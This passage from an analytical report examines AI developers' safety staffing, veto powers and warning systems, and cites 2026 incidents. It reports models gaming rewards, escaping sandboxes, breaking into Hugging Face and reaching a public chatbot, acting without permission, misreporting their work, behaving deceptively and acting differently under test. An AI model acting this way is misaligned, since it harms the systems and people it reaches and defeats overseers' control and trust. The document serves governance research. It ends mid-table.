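| Share of staff | Hours spent on safety, divided by the hours of all technical staff | Safety work has not kept up with the company's growth |
| Share of computing power | Chip-hours used for safety research and testing, divided by all chip-hours in the same quarter | Safety staff cannot run the experiments they need |
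| Senior vacancies | Days in the past year when a senior safety post had no permanent holder | Nobody has the standing to argue with other executives |
| Relative turnover | Percentage of safety staff who left, divided by the percentage of other technical staff who left | People who know the risks have lost confidence |
| Outside experience | Percentage of safety staff who have worked for years in another hazardous industry | The company learns only from its own mistakes |
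| Testing time | Working days between testers receiving the final model and the decision to release it | Testers miss problems that take time to find |
| Work waiting per reviewer | Unfinished reviews divided by the number of reviewers | Reviewers will start to take shortcuts |

Of the seven indicators, the backlog per reviewer has the best support from other sectors, since nurses' workload predicted patients' deaths. The studies of bank risk officers also give some reason to watch senior vacancies. Nobody has tested whether any of the seven predicts failure at an AI developer.

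### Who counts as safety staff?

Suppose a developer with 2,000 technical staff has a safety team of 60, and another 90 people in product teams spend half their time on safety. The company could truthfully say that safety staff make up 3% of the total (the team alone), 7.5% (everyone who does any safety work) or about 5% (their combined hours). Two developers' figures can be compared only if both count in the same way.

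Safety staff also do very different work. One may stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice while another studies whether a model would deceive its testers. Customers notice bad advice, so a company under pressure is more likely to cut the research on deception, and total headcount would not show it. Growth figures are also incomplete because they leave out workload. Google DeepMind's team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% the year before and 37% so far that year. A team growing that fast would still fall behind if the number of models it had to examine doubled.

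Developers also disagree about where safety staff belong in the organisation. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Chen's memo to staff also cited faster training, shorter release cycles and the growing difficulty of coordinating safety work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). A separate team that sees a model only at the end of development may find a problem after others have made the decisions that caused it.

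Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* presents both that argument and the opposing one, that an independent team can act as a counterweight to people whose job is to make models more capable. Evidence on banks' reporting lines favours independence, but a separate team can still depend on other executives for money and computing power.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members into generative AI product work. A count of dedicated teams would have registered this as a total loss, but a headcount would have barely changed. Neither measure shows whether those people could still object to a launch. It would be more useful to know who sets their goals and decides their pay.

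### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

Safety researchers need computing power to train and question the large models whose behaviour they study. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised in *Introducing Superalignment* to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over the next four years.

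Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the safety team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, never received anything close to the promised 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. A later *New Yorker* investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

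Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI did not respond to him. Five said the trouble worsened after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. But they agreed that the team got far less than 20%, and Leike's public statement supports them.

Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept the pledge because OpenAI had not defined it precisely. One of Kahn's sources said that the team was never told whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Suppose the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, so that the pledge could mean 20 units a year or 5. If OpenAI's total capacity doubled every year, it would reach 800 units in the fourth year, and the pledged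 amount would be 2.5% or 0.6% of the total. A share of 1% to 2% in the first year would not break the pledge if most of the computing power was due at the end.

OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and expected other teams to contribute. A usable pledge would state how many chip-hours are due each quarter and which projects count. Inside the company, a simpler sign is how often executives refuse safety researchers' requests for computing power compared with other researchers' requests. Every research team wants more chips, so the comparison matters more than the number of refusals.

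### Dissolved teams and senior departures

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. In October 2024, when Miles Brundage left, OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team he led, which advised on whether the company and society were prepared for much more capable AI. In 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which had worked on keeping the company to its stated mission. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist.

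A dissolved team's work may continue elsewhere, but its members lose a shared budget and a leader who can ask for more. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member of the Superalignment team with enough influence to argue successfully for its computing power. To find out whether a reorganisation has weakened safety work, an inspector could list a team's projects on the day it is dissolved and check six months later which have an owner, a budget and recent results.

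Senior staff continued to leave in 2026. Johannes Heidecke, who had run OpenAI's safety systems since 2024, announced his departure in July, as the company merged its safety and research teams. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. Saachi Jain became interim head while the company looked for a permanent one. The arrangement was less serious than the vacancy at Silicon Valley Bank, because Jain had already led safety teams at OpenAI and the company had a separate head of preparedness. An interim head may still find it harder to oppose a launch, particularly if they hope for the permanent job.

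Within weeks of Heidecke's announcement, Achiam had reportedly left, as had Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Bakalar had been at OpenAI less than a year and was reportedly its only dedicated ethicist. A turnover rate is useless for a post with one holder, and the relevant indicator is whether anyone takes over the work.

Anthropic has also lost safety staff. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He gave no specific reason for leaving but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) links his resignation, and those of two xAI co-founders in the same week, to tension between safety and revenue. The article gives no evidence that the co-founders left over safety. People also leave because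 of fatigue, wealth or a better job offer, and the press rarely reports on those who stay.

### How many departures would be abnormal?

Suppose a safety team has 100 members, replaces anyone who leaves, and loses 15% of its staff in a typical year. On average, 3.75 people leave each quarter. If they leave at a steady rate and independently of one another, the number of departures in a quarter follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly *k* departures is e<sup>−3.75</sup> × 3.75<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!. The table shows sums of these probabilities alongside those for a team whose turnover has doubled.

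| Departures in one quarter | Probability if 15% leave a year | Probability if 30% leave a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 52% | 94% |
| 7 or more | 9% | 62% |
| 9 or more | 1.5% | 34% |
| 10 or more | 0.5% | 22% |

Even if nothing were wrong, four or more people would leave the team in about half of all quarters. Nine or more departures in a quarter would be abnormal, since chance alone would produce that many only about once in 17 years. But an observer who followed six teams of this size for five years would see 120 quarterly figures, and about two of them would be nine or higher by chance.

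A threshold of nine would also miss most of the quarters in which turnover had doubled. Yearly totals are more reliable. The probability that 25 or more people leave in 12 months is about 1% if turnover is normal and 84% if it has doubled. But the company might lose a quarter of its safety staff before anyone reacts to a yearly total, so it makes sense to watch both the quarterly and yearly figures.

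The significance of departures also depends on the size of the team and on turnover elsewhere in the company. Four departures in a quarter from a team of 25 are about as unusual as nine from a team of 100. If 7.5% of all other technical staff left in the same quarter, perhaps because they had just been able to sell their shares, a safety team of 100 with the same turnover rate would lose nine or more people about a third of the time. Nine departures would then be weak evidence of a problem specific to the safety team.

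However, people don't always leave independently. Rosie Campbell resigned from OpenAI, citing a change in its culture after important colleagues left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. If one resignation prompts another, clusters will be more common than the Poisson calculation predicts, and a single cluster is weaker evidence that many people independently lost confidence. A cluster is still a serious problem, because the company loses those people's skills whatever their reasons for leaving.

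OpenAI's loss of safety staff in 2024 is hard to explain by chance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) in August that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. With 15% yearly turnover, a group of 30 would lose about three people in eight months, and the chance of losing 14 would be less than one in 100,000. Even with 30% turnover, it would be well below 1%. These figures are one critic's estimate for a narrowly defined group, but they would have to be badly wrong for ordinary turnover to explain the drop.

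Heidecke, Achiam and Bakalar's departures are harder to judge. If OpenAI had ten senior safety posts with 15% yearly turnover, the chance of three people leaving them in one quarter would be less than 1%. With 20 such posts, it would be about 4%. The figure would change again if Achiam, who was chief futurist by then, did not count as safety staff. An analyst who decides whom to include after seeing who left can make almost any quarter look alarming, so the company should set the list of posts in advance.

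### What did David Robinson say was missing?

A departing employee's account of how the company works may be better evidence than the departure itself. In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and helped draft the company's safety framework.

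David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, argued in an NPR interview that the company still worked by trial and error, releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appeared. He said this had worked well for chatbots but was inadequate for AI agents that act in the world. He compared AI developers with airports, where a tired mechanic can make a mistake without causing a disaster because other safeguards will catch it (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

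Robinson did not blame individuals, writing, "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He also called the recent failures typical of the industry, so his essay is weak evidence that OpenAI is worse than its rivals.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when necessary. According to Mint, it also said it was working more with external evaluators and improving its monitoring during training. This does not contradict Robinson's main claim, because a company can pause whenever something goes wrong and still be relying on trial and error. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to show how many serious problems it found before they caused harm and how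 many after, and neither the essay nor the reply gives those figures.

One of his criticisms, according to an account of the essay in Wprost's *Ekspert od bezpieczeństwa OpenAI. „Firmy budujące AI są dalece niewystarczająco ostrożne*, is that OpenAI lacks specialists in aviation and nuclear safety. This is easier to check, because an inspector could review employees' work histories. Such specialists would know how to design safeguards that fail independently and how to investigate a near miss. But Boeing and the Davis-Besse plant had many experts in aviation and nuclear power, so hiring them does not guarantee safety.

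Some AI hazards also have no close equivalent in those industries. A valve works the same whether or not it is being inspected, but The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reported Robinson's warning that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested and may behave differently once in use.

Few employees of a fast-growing company have been there long, even when turnover is low, so an observer could easily mistake short tenure for a sign that people leave quickly. Robinson was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years. In a company that doubled in size every year and never lost anybody, only about 9% of employees would have been there that long.

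### Does less testing time mean worse testing?

According to 2025 reports, OpenAI had cut some testers' time from months to days. Such a cut matters most if dangerous capabilities take a long time to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Suppose testers have the same chance of finding a particular flaw each day, and need 60 days on average. They would have a 95% chance of finding it within six months, but only an 11% chance within a week. If automation let them work ten times as fast, their chance of finding it within a week would rise to 69%. They would need to work about 26 times as fast to match six months of testing. Faster testing can therefore make up for some lost time, and a developer could measure how much by planting known flaws in a model and recording how long testers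 take to find them.

Testing time also means little if testers examine a different version of the model from the one released, and the *Financial Times* reported that companies often test earlier versions. Testing an earlier version is useful preparation, but later training can change how the model behaves, so testing time should be measured from when testers receive the final version.

For other developers, the public record mostly shows when they published safety reports. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model several weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. A late report may mean that the company tested the model late, or that it tested on time and was slow to write up the results, and outsiders cannot tell which.

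### The backlog at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company's review of training tasks fell behind. Anthropic calls each task, together with its automatic reward, an "environment". Some environments are faulty and let a model earn the reward by cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person then had to decide whether each was faulty.

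In February 2026 Anthropic undid three days of training on one model after noticing that it was gaming its rewards. By spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and faults were accumulating despite its efforts to remove them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

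In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as opportunities to cheat and broken tasks. It also rebuilt the system and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training.

Anthropic tested the effect of such faults by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows why the backlog mattered, though it exaggerates the danger because Anthropic selected only environments that allowed cheating. Anthropic suspects that the faults left in its real training contributed to incidents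 in which its models gained access to real computer systems without permission, but it has not established this.

A review system can seem to work well until shortly before it breaks down. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and work arriving at random, the average wait equals *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average length of a review, where *u* is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy. If a review takes a day, the wait is four days when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, nine days at 90% and 19 days at 95%. An increase in work of less than a fifth can make the wait almost five times as long. The fraction of time reviewers are busy is therefore a better early warning than the number of missed deadlines.

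Overworked reviewers can also keep the queue short by being less careful. Anthropic found that some reviewers had wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for too long. It did not say whether the reviewers were rushed. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments for product changes. Automation would shorten the wait even if the software missed problems that people had been catching. Someone therefore needs to check a sample of the decisions as well as count them.

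Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, transferred some researchers, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. This shows that a developer can quickly put more people on a problem when its leaders decide to. But in this effort Anthropic overlooked the tests that outside organisations ran on its models, and the incidents it disclosed on 30 July had happened during those tests. An observer who counted only the people working on safety and security would have recorded a sharp improvement shortly before the disclosure.

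Anthropic wrote this account after a public failure and had reason to emphasise its efforts, but it also admitted mistakes that outsiders could not have discovered. Other developers may have had similar backlogs and not mentioned them, so ranking Anthropic below them on this evidence would be unfair and would discourage disclosure.

### Three indicators for safety staffing

The indicators below cover turnover, workload and testing time, again with untested thresholds.

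| Indicator | Data source | Proposed trigger and action | Innocent explanation | Way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff who left in the past 12 months, compared with the number expected from turnover among other technical staff | Personnel records, using a list of safety posts fixed at the start of the year | A total that chance would produce less than about 1% of the time, such as 25 out of 100 when 15% of other staff left: the board's chair has an outsider interview the leavers within 30 days | A rival has made generous offers to specialists in one field | Change people's job titles, or move them to another team before they leave |
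| Percentage of reviewers' time taken up by reviews, and percentage of dismissed flags that a second reviewer would have upheld | Weekly review records and a monthly random sample of dismissed flags | Reviewers busy more than 85% of the time for four weeks, or more than 5% of dismissals wrong: the head of training stops adding environments until both figures recover | A new monitor has produced a temporary surge of flags | Make the monitor less sensitive, or choose a second reviewer who rarely disagrees |
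| Working days that testers had with the final version of a model, as a percentage of the days planned when training began | Access logs and the dated test plan | Below 80%: the executive responsible for the release postpones it until testers have had the missing days | Better tools find planted flaws as reliably in less time | Plan too little time from the start, or call a major new model a minor update |

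## Who can stop a training run or a release, and does that power hold?

A company can release a model even after its safety staff find a dangerous flaw, because those staff don't make the release decision. Developers often say that a committee or board has "oversight" of releases, but that word can refer to four different powers.

Someone with the power to advise can recommend a stop, but whoever is in charge may ignore the advice. Someone with the power to delay can hold up a project for a fixed time or until staff have met a condition. A veto is a refusal that stands until the person who made it withdraws it. An override replaces someone else's decision. For example, a board can halt a release that the chief executive approved, or a chief executive can release a model that a safety committee rejected. If the chief executive can quickly override the committee, the committee's veto only delays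 the release briefly.

An inspector can often find out which power a body has by asking who has the final say when the head of safety opposes a training run or release and the chief executive supports it. The inspector should then ask who can dismiss that decision-maker.

### The three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The first line is the research and product teams, which create the risks and must control them day to day. The second is the specialists in risk, law, security and ethics who help those teams and challenge their judgement. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

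Suppose a research team tests a new model and finds nothing alarming. A second-line risk specialist asks whether the tests could have missed a dangerous ability, and may recommend more. Some months later, an auditor picks several releases and checks whether the specialists received the results in time and what happened to their objections. The auditor can do this without knowing whether the model was dangerous.

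In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued that internal audit would give directors a more accurate view of the company's risks, and that auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. Directors otherwise depend heavily on what they hear from the executives they are meant to supervise. Schuett bases his case on accepted practice in other industries, and there is little direct evidence that internal audit prevents failures. Silicon Valley Bank failed despite having a risk management programme and an internal audit function.

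The three lines model also assigns tasks rather than powers, so a company can fill every role in it while allowing the second and third lines only to advise.

### Who has the last word at each developer?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of the company's leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without it. The group has no ability to "filibuster", so it cannot force a delay. Banks whose risk officer likewise reported to the chief executive fared worse in the financial crisis.

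OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had been a member until then.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer both approved training and release decisions. Jared Kaplan, who became the responsible scaling officer in 2024, is also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he had to judge the risks of research that he helped to lead.

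Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect most of its directors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the trust and the board must both approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers already create. This gives the trust a veto, but the executives it is meant to check can avoid that veto by concluding that the total risk is low enough to need no comparison with rivals.

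The trust's other new powers concern information. According to Anthropic (2026), since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and the company needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. An earlier amendment that month clarified that Anthropic can still pause development whenever it sees fit. Executives can use that freedom, but it does not give anyone the power to force them to pause.

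The other developers disclose less. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required an "appropriate" governance body to accept a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before the general release of any model that had reached a threshold. It named three internal councils that might approve the company's response to a threshold but did not specify which would decide. Meta's framework from the same month left the decision to an unnamed "leadership team". In August 2025 xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, promised to give each main hazard a "risk owner" but did not specify who approves a release.

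| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule them | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person they designate | Board, advised by its Safety and Security Committee | How often leaders reject the group's advice |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk teams | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer, under the 2025 policy | Board, with the trust's approval also needed in some cases | Whether the two have ever disagreed |
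| Google DeepMind | Safety teams | One of several internal councils | Senior executives at Google and its parent, Alphabet | Which council has the last word |
| Meta | Research, product and specialist reviewers | A leadership team | Chief executive, who controls most shareholder votes | Who belongs to the team |
| xAI | Risk owners | Not stated | Not stated | Who approves a release |

### Who appoints the overseers?

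OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. This duty protects directors who delay a profitable release for the public's sake, but members of the public cannot sue directors who don't. American courts also give the directors of ordinary companies wide discretion, so Google's or Meta's directors could probably defend a cautious delay too. The legal form therefore matters less than who chooses the directors. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg can replace any director who tries to restrain him.

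OpenAI adopted this form in October 2025, when it completed the restructuring on which half of SoftBank's investment depended. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is incorporated and based, agreed not to oppose the restructuring on several conditions:

- The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the operating company's directors.
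- When those directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and it can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own thresholds.
- The committee's chair may attend meetings of the operating company's board but may not be a member of it.

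On paper, this is the strongest veto at any of the five developers, and the company cannot simply rewrite it as it could a safety framework. However, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the operating company's board at the time of the restructuring. The conditions required only two directors, including the committee's chair, to serve on the foundation's board alone, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange this. Most of the people who might reverse a release could therefore have taken part in approving it. The foundation also received about a quarter of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion, so a stop that lowered the share price would reduce the foundation's wealth.

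At Anthropic, the board chose the first trustees and the trustees elect their successors, which should make the trust more independent over time. But when Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent. Trustees in that position have to consider how far they can push shareholders before the shareholders use that right. The size of the required majority, and who holds those votes now that the company is listed, therefore matter as much as the powers themselves.

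### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board has tested its formal power once. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company and had a clear legal right to dismiss him.

Within days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and computing supplier, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman was back as chief executive by 22 November, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Altman rejoined the board the following March, after a law firm it hired concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

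If that conclusion is right, the episode is an imperfect test of a safety veto, because the directors were not trying to stop a particular model and gave staff almost no explanation. Employees might well have accepted a board order to postpone one release for stated reasons. But the directors' legal authority lasted only as long as staff and investors went along with it, and a board that blocked a very valuable model would need their cooperation too.

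The directors' use of such a drastic power also matters, because a board that can dismiss the chief executive but has no established way to postpone a release will tend to do nothing until relations have collapsed. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes the framework that OpenAI issued soon afterwards, which gave the directors a milder option by placing the board at the top of a hierarchy for decisions about risky models. But the chief executive, whom the board had just failed to remove, would appoint the Safety Advisory Group.

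A company can also get round a veto by not asking for approval. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without asking the board first. Microsoft denied this when *The New York Times* reported it in June 2024, but later confirmed it. A list of the board's decisions would not have shown the problem, so an inspector has to compare approvals with the models people are using.

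### OpenAI's stops in August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped work on some of its most valuable projects three times in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. On 7 August, the company concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some training of models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* added that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold.

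Altman presented the August pause as the company's own choice. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes his post as saying, "We have paused some frontier RL training" (RL, or reinforcement learning, is training by reward). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the pause brought significant costs and delays to research, and that new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered.

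OpenAI's framework already required the company to halt further development of any model that reached the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was still rewriting it when Astra came close. Some training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met the new security standards, while many other tasks stayed on hold. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical and set out the safeguards it would require.

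This sequence is consistent with the rule, because OpenAI had not made a formal finding in August and had specified safeguards by the time it made one. But OpenAI itself decided when the threshold applied, wrote the standard for lifting the halt and judged whether it had met that standard. If an outside body had held a veto, OpenAI would have needed its agreement on at least one of those steps.

The September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when a model in training exploited a flaw in the network's defences and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Under the rule OpenAI described in August, staff who received such an alert were expected to pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they could establish that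 the alert was false. Either the alert took a long time to reach them or they did not follow the rule.

OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has also built a central control that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to shut itself down. The control saves little time if people still need two hours to give the order, so the time from alert to order is a better measure of whether the power to stop works.

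The third stop was OpenAI's decision not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Internal tests had found that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking for permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, who had become interim head of safety systems in July, explained the decision to the press. Her role suggests that an interim head can defend a stop in public, though it is not known who first proposed this one.

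### Does a stop by management show that a veto exists?

The press accounts of these decisions quote executives, and none mentions a vote by the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, though both may have been involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that each stage of a model's development requires a safety review, and that the review's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. This wording doesn't establish whether either body considered GPT-6.1 Astra before the company shelved it.

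The stops do count in OpenAI's favour. They show that its executives can halt expensive work, and that bad test results can reach someone willing to act on them. The shelved release is better evidence of this than the pauses, because the pauses came after models had already escaped their restrictions, when continuing would have been hard to defend. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results alone. But it was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so holding back an improved version probably cost it less than withholding a new product.

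None of this shows what would have happened if the executives had wanted to go ahead. Cautious executives will stop a dangerous project whether or not anyone can overrule them, so the same events could occur with or without a strong veto. A veto makes a difference only when the overseers and the executives disagree, and the one public example of that at OpenAI ended with the overseers losing their seats. Employees and the public currently depend on the chief executive's judgement, which may be good but may change when the company is short of money or a rival is ahead.

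### The case against strong vetoes

OpenAI's rule against filibusters has a reasonable purpose. Without it, an advisory group could block a release simply by failing to meet, without having to give reasons. Delay can also be dangerous, because the new model may fix a flaw in the one customers are already using, and a broad halt in training can interrupt safety research. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to give safety work priority as it moved projects into more secure environments.

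Whoever holds a veto may also use it too often. They would share the blame for a disaster but get little credit for a useful model, so refusing is safer for them. If they refuse too many harmless projects, managers will learn to describe projects in ways that avoid review.

These arguments apply much more to approving a release than to an emergency stop. A developer could let any of several people stop a run immediately, as on the deck of an aircraft carrier, but require a senior decision to restart it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already works this way, since staff are supposed to pause unless they can show that nothing is wrong. For releases, a veto could expire after a fixed period, such as ten working days, unless its holder gives written reasons and the board upholds them.

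Adding more people with a veto can weaken safety by diffusing responsibility. Suppose one reviewer who knows the decision is theirs alone would catch 80% of serious flaws. A company replaces that reviewer with three, all of whom must approve a release. If each still caught 80%, independently of the others, only 0.8% of the flaws would get past all three. But if each relied on the others and caught just 40%, the three would miss 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or about 22%, slightly more than the 20% the single reviewer would miss. The figures are invented, but they show why a named person should be responsible for each decision, even if a committee can overrule them.

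The remaining danger is that a committee rubber-stamps releases. If 98 of every 100 proposed releases are acceptable, a committee that approves everything unread will be right 98% of the time, and the company can cite its approval as proof of care. OpenAI's committee is especially exposed to this because it relies on company leaders to brief it on safety tests. Directors with their own source of information are harder to mislead. In November 2026, OpenAI began to let four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). If those assessors can take their findings straight to the committee, they will do part of the job Schuett wanted internal audit to do.

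The objections are good reasons to limit how many people hold a veto and how long it lasts, but they do not justify leaving the final decision to the executives who gain most from a release.

### Counting refusals

Counting the releases an overseer has blocked is a weak test of its power, because the count will usually be zero even if the overseer is effective. Suppose a company makes six major releases a year, and an effective board would disagree with management over 5% of them and block those. The chance that the board blocks none in a year is 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 74%, and the chance that it blocks none in five years is about 21%. It would take 59 releases, or nearly ten years, for the chance that an effective board had blocked none to fall below 5%.

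A strong veto can also make refusals rarer, because managers who expect a refusal will withdraw the proposal or fix the model first. The log should therefore include lesser interventions, such as extra tests overseers demanded and proposals managers changed after an objection. This follows Hopkins's advice for events too rare to measure as a rate.

The indicators below are again untested proposals.

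| Indicator | Data source | Proposed trigger and action | Innocent explanation | Way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in the safety framework for which the company has named one person who decides and another person or body who can overrule them | The published framework and the board's record of who holds which powers | Any threshold without both names when training begins: the board's chair suspends the run until the company has filled the gap | Someone has just left, and a deputy is covering the post | Name a decider who depends on the chief executive for pay and promotion |
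| Decisions to go ahead against the advice of safety staff or without asking them | A log kept by the board's secretary, matched each month against the models in use | One case: the board's safety committee reviews it within five working days, and the release waits until then | The advice relied on a test that later proved faulty | Persuade advisers to soften their recommendation before anyone writes it down |
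| Stops, conditions or extra tests that overseers imposed against management's wishes | Committee minutes, and successive drafts of release proposals | None in 12 months: internal audit gives the committee a realistic proposal with a planted flaw and checks whether it would find the flaw and could stop the release | Managers consult the committee early and fix problems before making a formal proposal | Propose a release that management does not want, so that the committee can be seen to block it |

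## Do warnings inside a developer reach someone who acts on them?

A developer may have enough safety staff and someone with the power to stop a dangerous test, yet carry on with the test because the warning never reaches that person. For a warning to work, a person or monitoring software must detect the problem, someone must report it, someone must understand what it means, someone must pass it to a person with authority, and that person must act. A company can measure each of these five stages mostly from records it already keeps.

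| Stage | Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Detection delay | Time from the first sign of a problem, as reconstructed later, to the first alert or observation |
| Reported | Unrecorded observations | Share of confirmed problems that staff had seen but never entered in the incident log |
| Understood | Wrong dismissals | Share of dismissed alerts that a later review finds valid |
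| Passed on | Time to escalation | Time from the first record until it reaches someone who can stop the activity |
| Acted on | Repeat findings | Share of problems that return after the company has marked them as fixed |

The first two measures cover only problems that the company eventually discovered, so they make a company that never looks for problems look better than it is. Planting harmless test problems and timing the response gives a fairer result.

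### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their restricted environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI described the weeks before the breach in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, both published on 26 August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
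|---|---|---|
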